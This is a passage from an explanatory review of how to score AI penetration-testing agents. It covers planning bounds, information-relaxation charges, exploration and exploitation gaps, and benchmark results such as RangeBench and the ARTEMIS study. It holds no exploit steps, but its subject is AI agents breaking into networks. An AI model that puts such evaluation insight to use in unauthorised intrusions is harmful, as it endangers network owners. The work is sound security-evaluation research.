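| 2 / 5 / 7 | 266 | 247 | 7% | 5.1 | 0.009 |
| 3 / 2 / 2 | 393 | 316 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 3 / 2 / 4 | 270 | 245 | 9% | 587 | 0.18 |
| 3 / 4 / 6 | 139 | 115 | 18% | 3,349 | 0.19 |
| 3 / 5 / 7 | No solution | 104 | – | – | 0.3 |

The contingent plans earned 7% to 20% less, which Shmaryahu and colleagues attribute partly to a planner that ignores costs and probabilities when it chooses actions. A version that chose actions at random earned 60 on the first network and between −14 and 7 on the others, so how the planner chooses actions affects the score.

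The percentages depend on rewards that the team chose by hand and calls the weakest part of its modelling. An agent receives 1,000 for reaching a target and −1,000 for giving up while a route remained. An evaluator who scores agents by cost should therefore run the plan on simulated networks and average its cost, rather than reuse the percentages. Contingent plans suit this better than Sarraute and colleagues' policies, which may give up when the expected reward no longer justifies the effort.

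Both approaches assume that the intruder knows which machines can connect to which. *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, an earlier version of the contingent-planning work, suggests adding scans that reveal a machine's neighbours, but warns that an intruder who knows nothing about the layout can't plan far ahead. If an agent has to discover the layout, scoring it against a policy that starts out knowing the layout is unfair, and the agent may have no way to match that policy's average cost.

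### Learned policies

A policy can also be learned by trial and error. Simon and colleagues trained policies on a simulator that draws a new network of five to eight hosts for every run, with new operating systems and programs on each host. The agent has to gain full control of two sensitive hosts, each worth 100 points. Each scan subtracts 1 point and each exploit subtracts 3.

After each action, the agent sees only the result of that action, so it needs some kind of memory to use what it learned earlier. Simon and colleagues compared five versions of PPO, a standard training algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Each version had a different memory:

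| Memory | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| None | Spread its actions over every type and took far more steps than the others |
| A fixed number of recent observations | Scanned a little, but mostly tried exploits one after another |
| A running table of everything discovered | Scanned the most, then chose matching exploits |
| LSTM, a neural network that compresses the past | Scanned, but took almost twice as many steps as the best versions |
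| Transformer-XL, a neural network that can look back at earlier observations | Never scanned; tried every exploit in turn |

The versions with recent observations, the running table and Transformer-XL all finished in about 15 to 20 steps on average. The running table earned the highest reward and reached its final level after 1 million training steps, compared with 2 million for Transformer-XL and 4 million for the rest. Each version had the same budget of 250 tuning trials, so unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the differences.

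When Simon and colleagues trained the running-table version on four fixed networks, it earned 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new ones. When they trained it on fresh networks instead, it earned 167 on both the training networks and new ones. The first agent could memorize its four networks, so the difference of 28 may partly reflect the value of knowing the network in advance. But the four networks may also have been easier, so the difference isn't a clean measurement of the information gap.

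Simon and colleagues say the running-table version achieved "what we consider an optimal policy", because it wasted few actions, but they didn't compute an optimum. Its average score of 167 is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable average on these networks. The running table doesn't record whether earlier actions failed, and a failed exploit is evidence about the host, so a policy that used this information might score higher.

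Training can also settle on a poor policy without obvious warning. The Transformer-XL version took about as many steps as the best one, and Simon and colleagues had to examine its actions to discover that it never scanned. Suppose every training run on the example network ended with a policy that tries A first. The best learned policy would then average 7.2. An evaluator who mistook this for the optimum would find no fault with an agent that tries A first and would calculate an impossible regret of −0.2 for one that scans.

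### Bounds from above and below

The average cost of any policy the agent could have followed is an upper bound on the information-relative optimum, because the best policy's average cost can't be higher. Decomposition, contingent planning and training all give upper bounds, provided the resulting policy has the same information and tools as the agent. The hindsight-optimal cost is a lower bound, because the information gap is never negative. In the example network, an evaluator who had never thought of scanning would still know that the optimum lies between 6 and 7.2.

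The lower bound is often well below the optimum. El Shar and Jiang (2020) use bounds of this kind to speed up training in *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning*, but warn that those based on perfect information can be quite loose. In *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, Balseiro and Brown (2019) attribute this to the high value of perfect information in many problems. In the network of ten identical-looking hosts, the lower bound is one attempt, while the optimum is 5.5.

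Giving the all-knowing planner less information can improve the bound. If it knows only which half of the ten hosts contains the open one, it needs three attempts on average, so the lower bound rises from one to three. But the evaluator then has to solve a planning problem that still contains uncertainty, which the bound was meant to avoid. An approximate solution may take more attempts than the optimal one, so it doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

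### Charging the all-knowing planner

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, let the planner know everything but penalize it for using information the agent wouldn't have. This method is called information relaxation because it relaxes the rule that a decision may depend only on what the agent has observed so far.

For problems that minimise cost, Haugh and Wang (2014), in *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games*, give a formula for the charge. When the planner knows the whole future, the charge for an action is

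average of *h*(next belief) − *h*(actual next belief)

Here *h* estimates the remaining cost from a given belief. The average covers every result that an ordinary agent would consider possible, weighted by its probability. The second term uses the result that the planner knows will occur. A better-than-average result adds the difference to the planner's cost, and a worse one subtracts it.

In the example network, the exact remaining cost is 2 after a successful attempt and 6 after a failed one. For an ordinary agent, the average remaining cost after trying A is therefore 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2. If the flaw is in A, the attempt will succeed, and the planner's penalty for knowing this in advance is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. If the flaw is in B, the attempt will fail, and the planner receives a credit of 6 − 3.2 = 2.8.

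Trying B leaves an average remaining cost of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8. The planner is charged 4.8 − 2 = 2.8 if the flaw is in B and credited 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 if it is in A. A scan carries no charge because it leaves a remaining cost of 6 wherever the flaw is. The final hop and any attempt made after an ordinary agent would know where the flaw is also carry no charge, because their results are certain.

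Adding the charges to the plain costs gives these totals:

| First action | Flaw in A | Flaw in B |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 7 + 0 = 7 | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| Try A | 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 | 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 |
| Try B | 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 | 6 + 2.8 = 8.8 |

The planner is given the flaw's location and may choose a different action in each column, but its lowest total is 7 in both. The average is therefore 7, which is the true optimum. Without the charges, it would go straight to the right host for a total of 6.

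The totals match the luck-corrected costs of poker-style scoring because both methods apply the same adjustment. To score an agent, an evaluator applies it to the actions the agent took. To bound the optimum, the evaluator lets a planner with full knowledge choose the actions that minimize the adjusted cost.

The bound is valid because the charges average to zero for any agent that doesn't use foreknowledge. For an agent that always tries A, the charges add 1.2 in 70% of networks and subtract 2.8 in the other 30%, and 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 2.8 = 0. The best ordinary policy therefore still averages 7 with the charges included. The planner could copy that policy, so its lowest average can't be more than 7.

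With exact remaining costs, the planner also can't get below 7. Min, Maglaras and Moallemi (2018), in *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties*, explain that the ideal charge exactly cancels the planner's gain from foreknowledge, so the planner gains nothing by departing from the best ordinary policy. In the ten-host network, for example, going straight to the open host takes one attempt plus a charge of 4.5 attempts, which gives the true optimum of 5.5.

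### Charges based on estimates

An evaluator who knew the exact remaining costs would already know the optimum. In practice, *h* is an estimate, perhaps the average cost of finishing with a simple policy. Suppose the evaluator of the example network estimates that finishing after a failed attempt costs *g* more than finishing after a successful one. The true value of *g* is 4. The charge for trying the right host is 0.3*g* if that host is A and 0.7*g* if it is B, and the credit for trying the wrong host is 0.3*g* if the flaw is in A and 0.7*g* if it is in B. The planner's lowest totals are:

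| Estimate *g* | Flaw in A | Flaw in B | Lower bound on the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no charges) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7 | 6.72 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 7 | 6.93 |
| 4 (exact) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 5.8 |

Every bound in the table is valid because the charges average zero for an ordinary agent whatever the estimate. A wrong estimate only weakens the bound. With *g* set to 10, the bound is even weaker than the plain hindsight-optimal cost, because the planner can collect a credit of 7 for deliberately trying A when the flaw is in B. An evaluator can try several estimates and keep the highest bound. If the probabilities are wrong, however, the charges no longer average zero, and the supposed lower bound may be above the optimum.

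On a larger network, the evaluator would estimate the bound by simulation:

1. Draw a network from the belief, along with the result of every attempt that depends on chance.
2. Find the planner's lowest total cost in that network, including charges.
3. Repeat for many networks and average the results.

Finding the lowest total involves no uncertainty, but it can still be difficult. The amount an action adds to the total depends on what an ordinary agent would believe at that point, and so on everything the planner has done so far. Dijkstra's algorithm on a graph of hosts is not enough, because two routes to the same host may leave an ordinary agent with different beliefs. The evaluator can simplify the search as long as the simplification never raises the lowest total. A planner that returns the first decent plan it finds would not give a valid lower bound, because that plan's total may be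 above the minimum.

A run also has no fixed length, because the number of attempts the intruder makes depends on the policy. Haugh and Wang point out that this makes it unclear how many chance results to draw in advance. As a remedy, they describe drawing the results from a distribution that doesn't depend on the actions and then reweighting them. This problem doesn't arise in the example network, where the location of the flaw determines everything.

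Brown and colleagues tested the method on stock control with unknown and changing demand and on the pricing of financial options. They report tight bounds with relatively little extra computation. Min and colleagues applied it to a problem closer to intrusion, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown average payouts and learns about each one by playing it. They offer a series of charges that give tighter bounds but take more computation. Sarraute and colleagues, Shmaryahu and colleagues, and Simon and colleagues compare their policies only with other policies, so readers can't tell how far the best of them is from the optimum.

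Min and colleagues also use the charges to produce policies. Before each action, the agent draws one possible future from its belief, finds the best plan for that future with charges included, and takes the plan's first step. It then updates its belief and repeats. In the example network, this agent would try A 70% of the time and B 30% if there were no charges, for an average cost of 0.7 × 7.2 + 0.3 × 8.8 = 7.68. With *g* set to 3, it would try A when it drew a flaw in A and scan when it drew a flaw in B, for an average cost of 0.7 × 7.2 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.14. The same rough estimate therefore gives both a lower bound of 6.93 and an upper bound of 7.14.

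### Regret as an interval

If the optimum lies between *L* and *U*, the decision regret of an agent with average cost *C* lies between *C* − *U* and *C* − *L*, with zero in place of a negative lower end. For the example network, the intervals are:

| Agent's first action | Average cost | Regret without charges (*L* = 6, *U* = 7.68) | Regret with *g* = 3 (*L* = 6.93, *U* = 7.14) | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
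| Scan | 7 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.07 | 0 |
| Try A | 7.2 | 0 to 1.2 | 0.06 to 0.27 | 0.2 |
| Try B | 8.8 | 1.12 to 2.8 | 1.66 to 1.87 | 1.8 |

Without charges, the evaluator can tell that trying B first is a bad policy but not whether trying A first is a mistake. Even rough charges are enough to show that trying A first is a small mistake. The scanning agent's regret is at most 0.07, so a developer has almost nothing to gain by improving its decisions on networks like these.

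If all the agents under test had the same information and tools, their results can narrow the interval. The scanning agent averages 7, which is below the earlier upper bound of 7.14, so 7 replaces it. The regret for trying A then lies between 0.2 and 0.27, and the regret for trying B between 1.8 and 1.87.

We can still rank two agents by average cost when their intervals overlap. Without charges, for example, the intervals for scanning and trying A overlap almost completely, but the average cost of trying A is 0.2 higher.

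In a real test, *C*, *L* and *U* are averages over a limited number of simulated networks, so each has a margin of error that widens the interval. Using the same networks for all three reduces the noise. El Shar and Jiang similarly keep their two bounds in the right order by applying the same penalties to the planner and to an ordinary policy on the same draws. The planner could always have copied the policy's actions, so its total is never higher.

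With *g* set to 3, an agent that tries A has a charged cost of 6.9 when the flaw is in A and 7.9 when it is in B, compared with 6.9 and 7 for the planner. The difference is 0 in 70% of networks and 0.9 in the rest, so it averages 0.27, the upper end of the interval for that agent. The agent's plain cost varies between 6 and 10, so estimating the charged difference to the same precision takes far fewer simulated networks.

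If the evaluator tries 20 policies on the same simulated networks and takes *U* from the one with the lowest average, that average is probably low partly by luck and may be below the true optimum. Running the chosen policy again on fresh networks removes this bias.

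## Scoring decisions without knowing the best policy

To calculate an interval for decision regret, an evaluator needs a list of possible networks, a probability for each, and a planner that can search them. Many evaluators have only a hand-built range and logs. They can still judge an agent's decisions against weaker standards that don't require knowing the best policy, but each standard measures only part of the regret or mixes it with something else.

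### Actions that no reasonable strategy would take

The most cautious approach is to count as errors only actions that nobody could defend. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, do this on a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time and sees only which neighbouring cells it can enter. Some cells contain tasks, which the agent discovers when it enters the cell. Many tasks have prerequisites, so the agent may find a task, leave to complete a prerequisite and come back. A run ends when the agent completes the final task or has made three times as many moves as the map has open cells.

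Park and colleagues separate errors of exploration from errors of exploitation. Exploitation here means using what the agent already knows, and has nothing to do with exploits against a host. At each step, they work out which cells are worth heading for. A frontier cell is an unvisited cell next to a visited one, and a task is ready if the agent knows where it is and has completed its prerequisites. There are four cases:

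| Situation | Useful destinations | Required move |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Frontier cells | Exploration |
| The final task is ready | The final task's cell | Exploitation |
| Only other tasks are ready, and no frontier cells remain | Cells with ready tasks | Exploitation |
| Only other tasks are ready, and frontier cells remain | Frontier cells and cells with ready tasks | Either |

In the last case, they accept both kinds of move, because choosing correctly between them would require the full map. A slightly longer route back to a known task may be worthwhile if it passes through several unseen cells.

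A move then passes the gain test if it enters a useful destination or brings the agent closer to at least one. Any other move is an error. This test alone is too lenient when there are several destinations, because an agent between two of them can step back and forth forever, getting closer to one with each step.

Park and colleagues therefore add a stale score, which covers the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a ready task:

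stale score = *c* + *e* + *n*

Here *c* is the number of independent loops in the agent's path, *e* counts crossings between the same two cells after the second, and *n* counts visits to the same cell after the second. The allowance of two comes from graph theory, where an efficient explorer without a map crosses each connection at most twice. When there are several useful destinations, a move that passes the gain test is still an error if it raises the stale score.

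Suppose an agent walks from cell 1 through cell 2 to cell 3 and back the same way. Its stale score is still 0, because checking a branch and coming back is reasonable. If it sets out for cell 3 again, its move into cell 2 is its third crossing between cells 1 and 2 and its third visit to cell 2, so the score rises to 2 and the move counts as an error.

An error counts as an exploration error if the step required exploration, an exploitation error if it required exploitation, and both if either was acceptable. Each error rate is the number of errors of that type divided by the number of steps at which that type of move was required or acceptable.

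Park and colleagues tested 13 language models 216 times each. In a linear fit, the logarithm of exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates between models (R² = 0.947), while exploitation error accounted for less than 1% (R² = 0.006). An agent can use its knowledge efficiently and still fail because it never finds the tasks it needs.

The close fit doesn't prove that poor exploration caused the failures, because an agent stuck for any reason keeps wandering and collecting errors until its budget runs out. Park and colleagues got better evidence by changing GPT-4.1's instructions. When they told it to prioritise exploration, its exploration error fell from 0.123 to 0.099 and its success rate rose from 63% to 80%. When they told it to prioritise exploitation, the error rose to 0.152 and the success rate fell to 50%.

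In another experiment, a simple program gave the agent a running summary of the cells it had visited, the frontier cells and the ready tasks. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9% to 88.9%. The summary contained only what the agent had already observed, so it didn't change the best achievable success rate, and the improvement must have come from better use of the same information. An evaluator could run the same experiment on a cyber range by giving the agent a running summary of its own log.

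Park and colleagues warn against using the error rates alone to compare agents' overall quality. An agent's path determines how often it faces each of the four cases, and therefore the denominators of its error rates. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in every run, but Gemini explored more than Claude on its way to known tasks in the second half of their runs.

### From one position to several footholds

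The agent on the grid is always in one place, but an intruder holds a growing set of hosts and can act from any of them, so the evaluator has to measure the distance to a useful destination from the nearest of those hosts. Switching between hosts isn't backtracking, and a loop in the order of the agent's actions doesn't indicate waste. The closest equivalent of a stale move is an action that can neither give new access nor reveal anything new. In the example network, such actions include repeating a scan, trying A again after it has failed and trying B after gaining control of A.

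The allowance of two repetitions doesn't carry over to networks either. In the example network, even a second attempt on a host is pointless. But if exploits work only 80% of the time, the best policy without a scan alternates between A and B, and in 4% of runs it makes a third attempt on A. An evaluator who allowed only two would wrongly count this as an error. Repeating a scan from a new foothold behind a firewall can also be useful.

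If the evaluator counts only actions that the agent could have known were useless, the result has a clear meaning in terms of regret. Let *W* be the average cost of these actions per run. An agent that skipped them would observe the same things and could otherwise behave identically, at an average cost of *C*(π) − *W*. No policy can average less than the information-relative optimum *V*, so

*C*(π) − *V* ≥ *W*

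The cost of useless actions is therefore a lower bound on decision regret, and the evaluator can calculate it without knowing *V*.

The bound can be very weak. In the example network, *W* is 0 for an agent that tries B first, although its regret is 1.8. On a range full of decoys, an agent that examines every new host in an arbitrary order learns something at each step, so none of its actions count as useless. Liu and colleagues blamed this kind of poor prioritisation for many failures in AgentCyberRange, and a rule that counts only indefensible actions can't detect it.

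A stricter evaluator can count every action that differs from the best one, but only if the best policy is known. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses grids for which it is known and reports the share of an agent's actions that are optimal. That share falls as the grids get larger and contain more obstacles. In the example network, this measure would count trying B first as a mistake, but it would count trying A first equally, even though the regret of trying A first is only 0.2.

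An agent can also use more prior knowledge in a network than on a grid. Park and colleagues gave tasks random four-character names so that models couldn't guess how the tasks were related. On four small maps, they also tried meaningful names from cooking. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45% with the meaningful names, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25%. Names and software versions in a real network also carry meaning, so an agent's score on an abstract grid may be a poor guide to how it chooses between real hosts.

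### What perfect use of the discoveries would have earned

An agent can fail because it discovered too little or because it made poor use of what it discovered. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate the two by asking how much a perfect planner could have earned with only the agent's discoveries. Let *R* be the agent's reward, *R*ᵏ the planner's reward and *R*\* the highest reward possible with full knowledge. Then

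exploration gap = *R*\* − *R*ᵏ

exploitation gap = *R*ᵏ − *R*

The two gaps add up to *R*\* − *R*, the total reward the agent missed. Neither can be negative as long as actions have predictable results.

In their example, the highest possible reward is 15. The agent first earns 9, the most possible with its knowledge, so the shortfall of 6 is all exploration gap. It then tries an unfamiliar path and earns only 3, but learns enough that a perfect planner with the same knowledge could earn 12. The total shortfall doubles to 12, while the exploration gap halves to 3. The other 9 is an exploitation gap. The agent gave up reward in this attempt to learn something it can use in the next.

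Grams and colleagues tested 11 language models in mazes and in grids of rooms containing balls worth between 1 and 10 points. An agent could collect up to three balls in each attempt, and it kept a record of earlier attempts on the same layout. The instructions told it to explore. The results for the final attempt in the grids of rooms, as shares of the highest possible reward, include:

| Agent | Total shortfall | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
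|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Large | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Random moves | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

o1-mini and GPT-4o have almost the same shortfall, but for opposite reasons. o1-mini discovered nearly everything of value but earned only about 60% of what a perfect planner could have earned with the same discoveries. GPT-4o discovered much less but earned about 80% of what was possible with its discoveries. Only o1-mini, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro had significantly smaller exploration gaps than an agent moving at random. These models are old, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

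The exploitation gap in this test isn't necessarily a mistake, because the agents were told to gather information for later. An intruder with only one run has no later attempt in which to use that information, so all the effort it uses counts toward its score.

### The shortest route through the discovered part

An evaluator can apply the same idea to an intrusion by building an attack graph of only the hosts, connections and flaws that had appeared in the agent's observations by a given step. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the shortest known route from the agent's footholds to the target, if there is one.

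Let *K* be the amount the agent had spent when its observations first contained a complete route, *D* the length of the shortest known route at that moment, *C* the final cost of the run and *H* the hindsight-optimal cost for that network. The excess splits as follows:

*C* − *H* = (*K* + *D* − *H*) + (*C* − *K* − *D*)

The first bracket is the exploration part, and the second is the exploitation part. For the example network, the results are:

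| Run | *K* | *D* | *C* | Exploration part | Exploitation part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan first | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Try A first, flaw in A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Try A first, flaw in B | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Scan twice | 1 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The exploration part still mixes necessary discovery with poor decisions. For an agent that tries A first, that part averages 1.2, of which 1.0 is the information gap and 0.2 is decision regret. Separating the two requires computing the information-relative optimum, which this method was meant to avoid.

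The exploitation part is more useful. Once the agent knew a complete route, it could have followed that route for a total of *K* + *D*, so if its average total is higher, the excess is decision regret. In a single run, the exploitation part can be negative, because an agent that keeps looking may find a better route. If the known route has a length of 12 and a scan that adds 1 to the total reveals a route of length 5, the scan and the new route together add 6 instead of 12.

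It would therefore be wrong to count every action after the first complete route as waste. *JET* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that answer questions about a codebase. It forces the agent to answer after every step, finds the earliest step with the highest-scoring answer and counts all later tool calls as over-exploration. On many questions, the agents kept exploring after their answers had stopped improving. But the agent doesn't see the scores and may have good reason to check an answer that turns out to be right. An intruder that has seen a complete and reliable route has less reason to keep exploring, because it can tell that the route leads to the target.

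This split also helps explain runs that never reach the target. The agent failed to discover enough if its observations never contained a complete route; otherwise, it failed to use what it had. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that must find the item someone is referring to in a conversation. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures happened before the agent had found the right item. Once it had, it chose correctly 87% to 91% of the time. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that exploration matters most, though an intruder has more left to do after the discovery.

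On a real range, it isn't always obvious when the agent has discovered a hop. A software version may suggest a flaw without proving it, so the evaluator needs a fixed rule for how much evidence counts as discovery. The graph should also include flaws that appeared in a tool's output but that the agent overlooked. Otherwise, the evaluator would mistake a failure to read the output for a lack of information.

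Finding the best use of the discoveries can be difficult in a complicated environment. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) instead gives each model's discoveries to the same small language model, Qwen3-4B, and measures how much its success rate changes. Qwen3-4B sometimes did worse with the results of bad exploration than with none. An evaluator could run the same test on a range by resetting the range to the same footholds and giving one fixed agent the notes from each run. However, when Grams and colleagues replaced their exact planner with Llama 3.3, Llama's results were too unreliable to measure exploration. A fixed agent therefore shows how useful the notes are to that agent, which may be much less than how useful they would be to a better one.

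### Giving the agent more information

Another approach is to change what the agent knows and see how much better it does. Jiang and colleagues did this with RangeBench, a set of 1,148 ranges built with their RangeFactory system. Every range has a chain of three vulnerable machines that the agent must take over in order, within 300 turns and one hour. The agent receives one of three levels of information. The lowest contains only the entry address and the objective. The middle level adds the network's topology, and the highest also adds the target services, their known flaws and any credentials the agent needs. The share of ranges completed was:

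| Model | Entry and objective | With topology | With services, flaws and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The topology adds 2 to 5 percentage points, and the final step, which provides the most detailed information, adds 17 to 36. Jiang and colleagues calculate a deliberately cautious margin of error of 16 points for comparisons between matched ranges. By that standard, the topology's effect could be noise, but the final step's effect is probably real for every model.

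Part of these gains may come from sparing the agent bad decisions, as with the hints in AgentCyberRange, so the gains don't measure the information gap. The one-hour limit also affects the result, because agents with less information are more likely to run out of time. The final step also combines several kinds of help. Jiang and colleagues note that naming a publicly known flaw may remind the model of something it learned in training. Credentials are more than information, since they let the agent do things it otherwise couldn't do until it found them.

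Jiang and colleagues logged Kimi-K3's runs with different amounts of information. Given only the entry address and objective, it took over the first machine in about 46% of runs and completed the chain in a third of those. Given the most detailed information, it took over the first machine in 74% of runs and completed the chain in 76% of those. The missing information made a larger difference after the first machine, as one would expect if the agent knows where to start but has to find the later machines itself.

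Even Kimi-K3 failed on 44% of ranges at the highest level, where it knew which machines to attack and which flaws they had. Undiscovered targets can't explain these failures, but poor execution, bad luck or the time limit could. Among runs that took over the first machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the chain, depending on the model.

An evaluator who wants to use this method to study route choice should give the agent one kind of extra information at a time and record how many commands it uses as well as whether it succeeds. If revealing which hosts are decoys saves an agent 40 commands on average, then better knowledge of the decoys can save that agent at most 40 commands on average.

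### A larger network around the same route

RangeBench also makes it possible to change the network without changing the route. Jiang and colleagues built each chain in four versions, with roughly 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. The three vulnerable machines and the information given to the agent stayed the same, and only the background machines varied. All the agents in this comparison had the most detailed information. The results for the smallest and largest networks were:

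| Model | Success, 7 machines | Success, 50 machines | Median tool calls, 7 machines | Median tool calls, 50 machines | Increase in calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 104 | 177 | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 110 | 189 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 30.6% | 114 | 198 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 19.2% | 70 | 106 | 51% |

Success rates fell by about 10 points for every model, although Jiang and colleagues' conservative margins of error for these differences include zero. The number of tool calls grew much more, by 51% to 74%.

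The three-hop chain is the same in both networks, so a score that divides the length of the shortest route by the number of calls would be 34% to 42% lower in the larger network at the median number of calls. If the agents had started with only an entry address, part of this drop would be unfair to them, because more background machines mean more places to look. For example, the information gap is 4.5 attempts with ten hosts that look alike and 24.5 with 50.

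Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for these agents' extra calls, because they already knew the topology, the target services and the flaws. A careful agent could have gone straight to the named machines, so the lowest achievable number of calls should hardly depend on how many background machines there are. Much of the increase is therefore probably decision regret. Jiang and colleagues attribute the increase to agents exploring background machines.

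Some of the extra calls may still have been reasonable, since an agent might want to check that its description of the network is accurate before relying on it. The medians also include failed runs, which are more common in the larger networks and may be longer. An evaluator could use the logs to count how many calls went to machines outside the chain. Repeating the comparison but giving the agent only the entry address would show how much faster the number of calls grows when the agent has to search.

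Background machines may also make the right choice harder to recognise. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested six web-browsing agents on finding a target among plausible alternatives. When the number of alternatives rose from one to three, the two strongest agents kept about 90% of their original exploration success, while the other four lost 26% to 49%. The correct item was always present, so the difference reflects how well each agent searched.

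A low call count doesn't necessarily mean an agent is efficient. GPT-5.6-Luna had a median of 86 calls across all network sizes, compared with 138 to 152 for the other models, but it also had the lowest success rate. Jiang and colleagues link this to giving up earlier and exploring less on difficult attacks. *DataClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on financial data, finds that failed runs with more exploration generally got further, but concludes that the length of exploration is a weak guide to useful progress. An evaluator should therefore compare call counts only between runs that reached the target, and report how many didn't. The comparison should also be limited to ranges that both agents completed, because otherwise an agent that finishes only the easy ranges will look more efficient than one that also finishes the hard ones.

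### Human professionals with the same starting information

Tung and colleagues compared AI agents with skilled humans based on their own view of what a human would do. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) instead recruited ten professionals to test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 hosts. They ran several AI agents on the same network, including their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one language model supervises others working in parallel.

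The professionals and the agents used the same kind of virtual machine. Each professional had an account with a student's permissions and could actively work for up to ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the comparison counted only its first ten. Each finding's score combined the severity of the flaw with the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it.

A version of ARTEMIS that used a mixture of models came second with 95.2 points, between the best professional at 111.4 and the next best at 90.0. A version using only GPT-5 scored 53.2, ahead of half the professionals. GPT-5 scored 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex software and 19.4 in another agent system, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

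The participants didn't start with quite the same information. Lin and colleagues report that the top-scoring professional had done a lot of reconnaissance from outside the network before receiving the virtual machine, which sped up the later work. Without that person, ARTEMIS would have come first. The main advantage of a human comparison is that nobody involved has the evaluator's map, and a head start like this can easily undo it.

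ARTEMIS and the professionals also had different actions available. ARTEMIS couldn't operate graphical interfaces properly and missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found using one. But it broke into an older server that modern browsers couldn't open, where the professionals gave up. The best achievable result depends on the tools as well as the information, so neither case is clear evidence of better or worse judgement.

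To find out why ARTEMIS missed some flaws, Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four that humans had found. The hints had five levels, from a detailed description down to the name of the host, and ARTEMIS had one attempt of up to two hours at each level. It found three of the four flaws with the most detailed hint, two with each of the next two levels, none with the fourth and one with only the host. ARTEMIS found every flaw at least once, which suggests that it could exploit them but had trouble recognising them. With a single attempt per level, chance could easily explain parts of the pattern, such as ARTEMIS finding one flaw with only the host's name but not with the most detailed hint.

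The study's scores are also unsuitable for judging a route, because there was no single target and Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded technically difficult attacks over easy ones. An intruder who wants to reach a target with the least effort should prefer the easy ones. The study also had too few participants for meaningful significance tests, and the university's staff let through suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked.

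A human baseline for routes would need everyone to have the same target, cost measure, starting notes and tools. The professionals' average cost, *C*ₕ, would then be an upper bound on the information-relative optimum, so the agent's decision regret would be at least *C*(π) − *C*ₕ. Suppose six of ten professionals scan first in the example network and four try A. Their expected cost is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7.2 = 7.08. An agent that tries B first has an expected cost of 8.8, so its regret is at least 1.72, close to the true 1.8. An agent that scans first has an expected cost of 7, which is 0.08 below the professionals' average.

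This bound fails if the professionals have information that the agent lacks. Their years of experience are a form of information that an evaluator can't remove or give to the agent in a briefing. Conversely, if the agent has learned about thousands of networks from its training data, beating the professionals doesn't prove that it makes better decisions. Even a good human baseline is imperfect. Lin and colleagues saw one of the best professionals note a vulnerable server and never return to it, whereas ARTEMIS would have immediately started a separate agent to investigate it.

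Like the agents, the professionals need to work on more than one network. If the flaw is in A for all ten, their average is 6.6, and an agent that scans looks 0.4 worse than the professionals. Moving the flaw between sessions would correct this, but each professional could then contribute only a few runs, and Lin and colleagues paid $2,000 for each ten-hour session.
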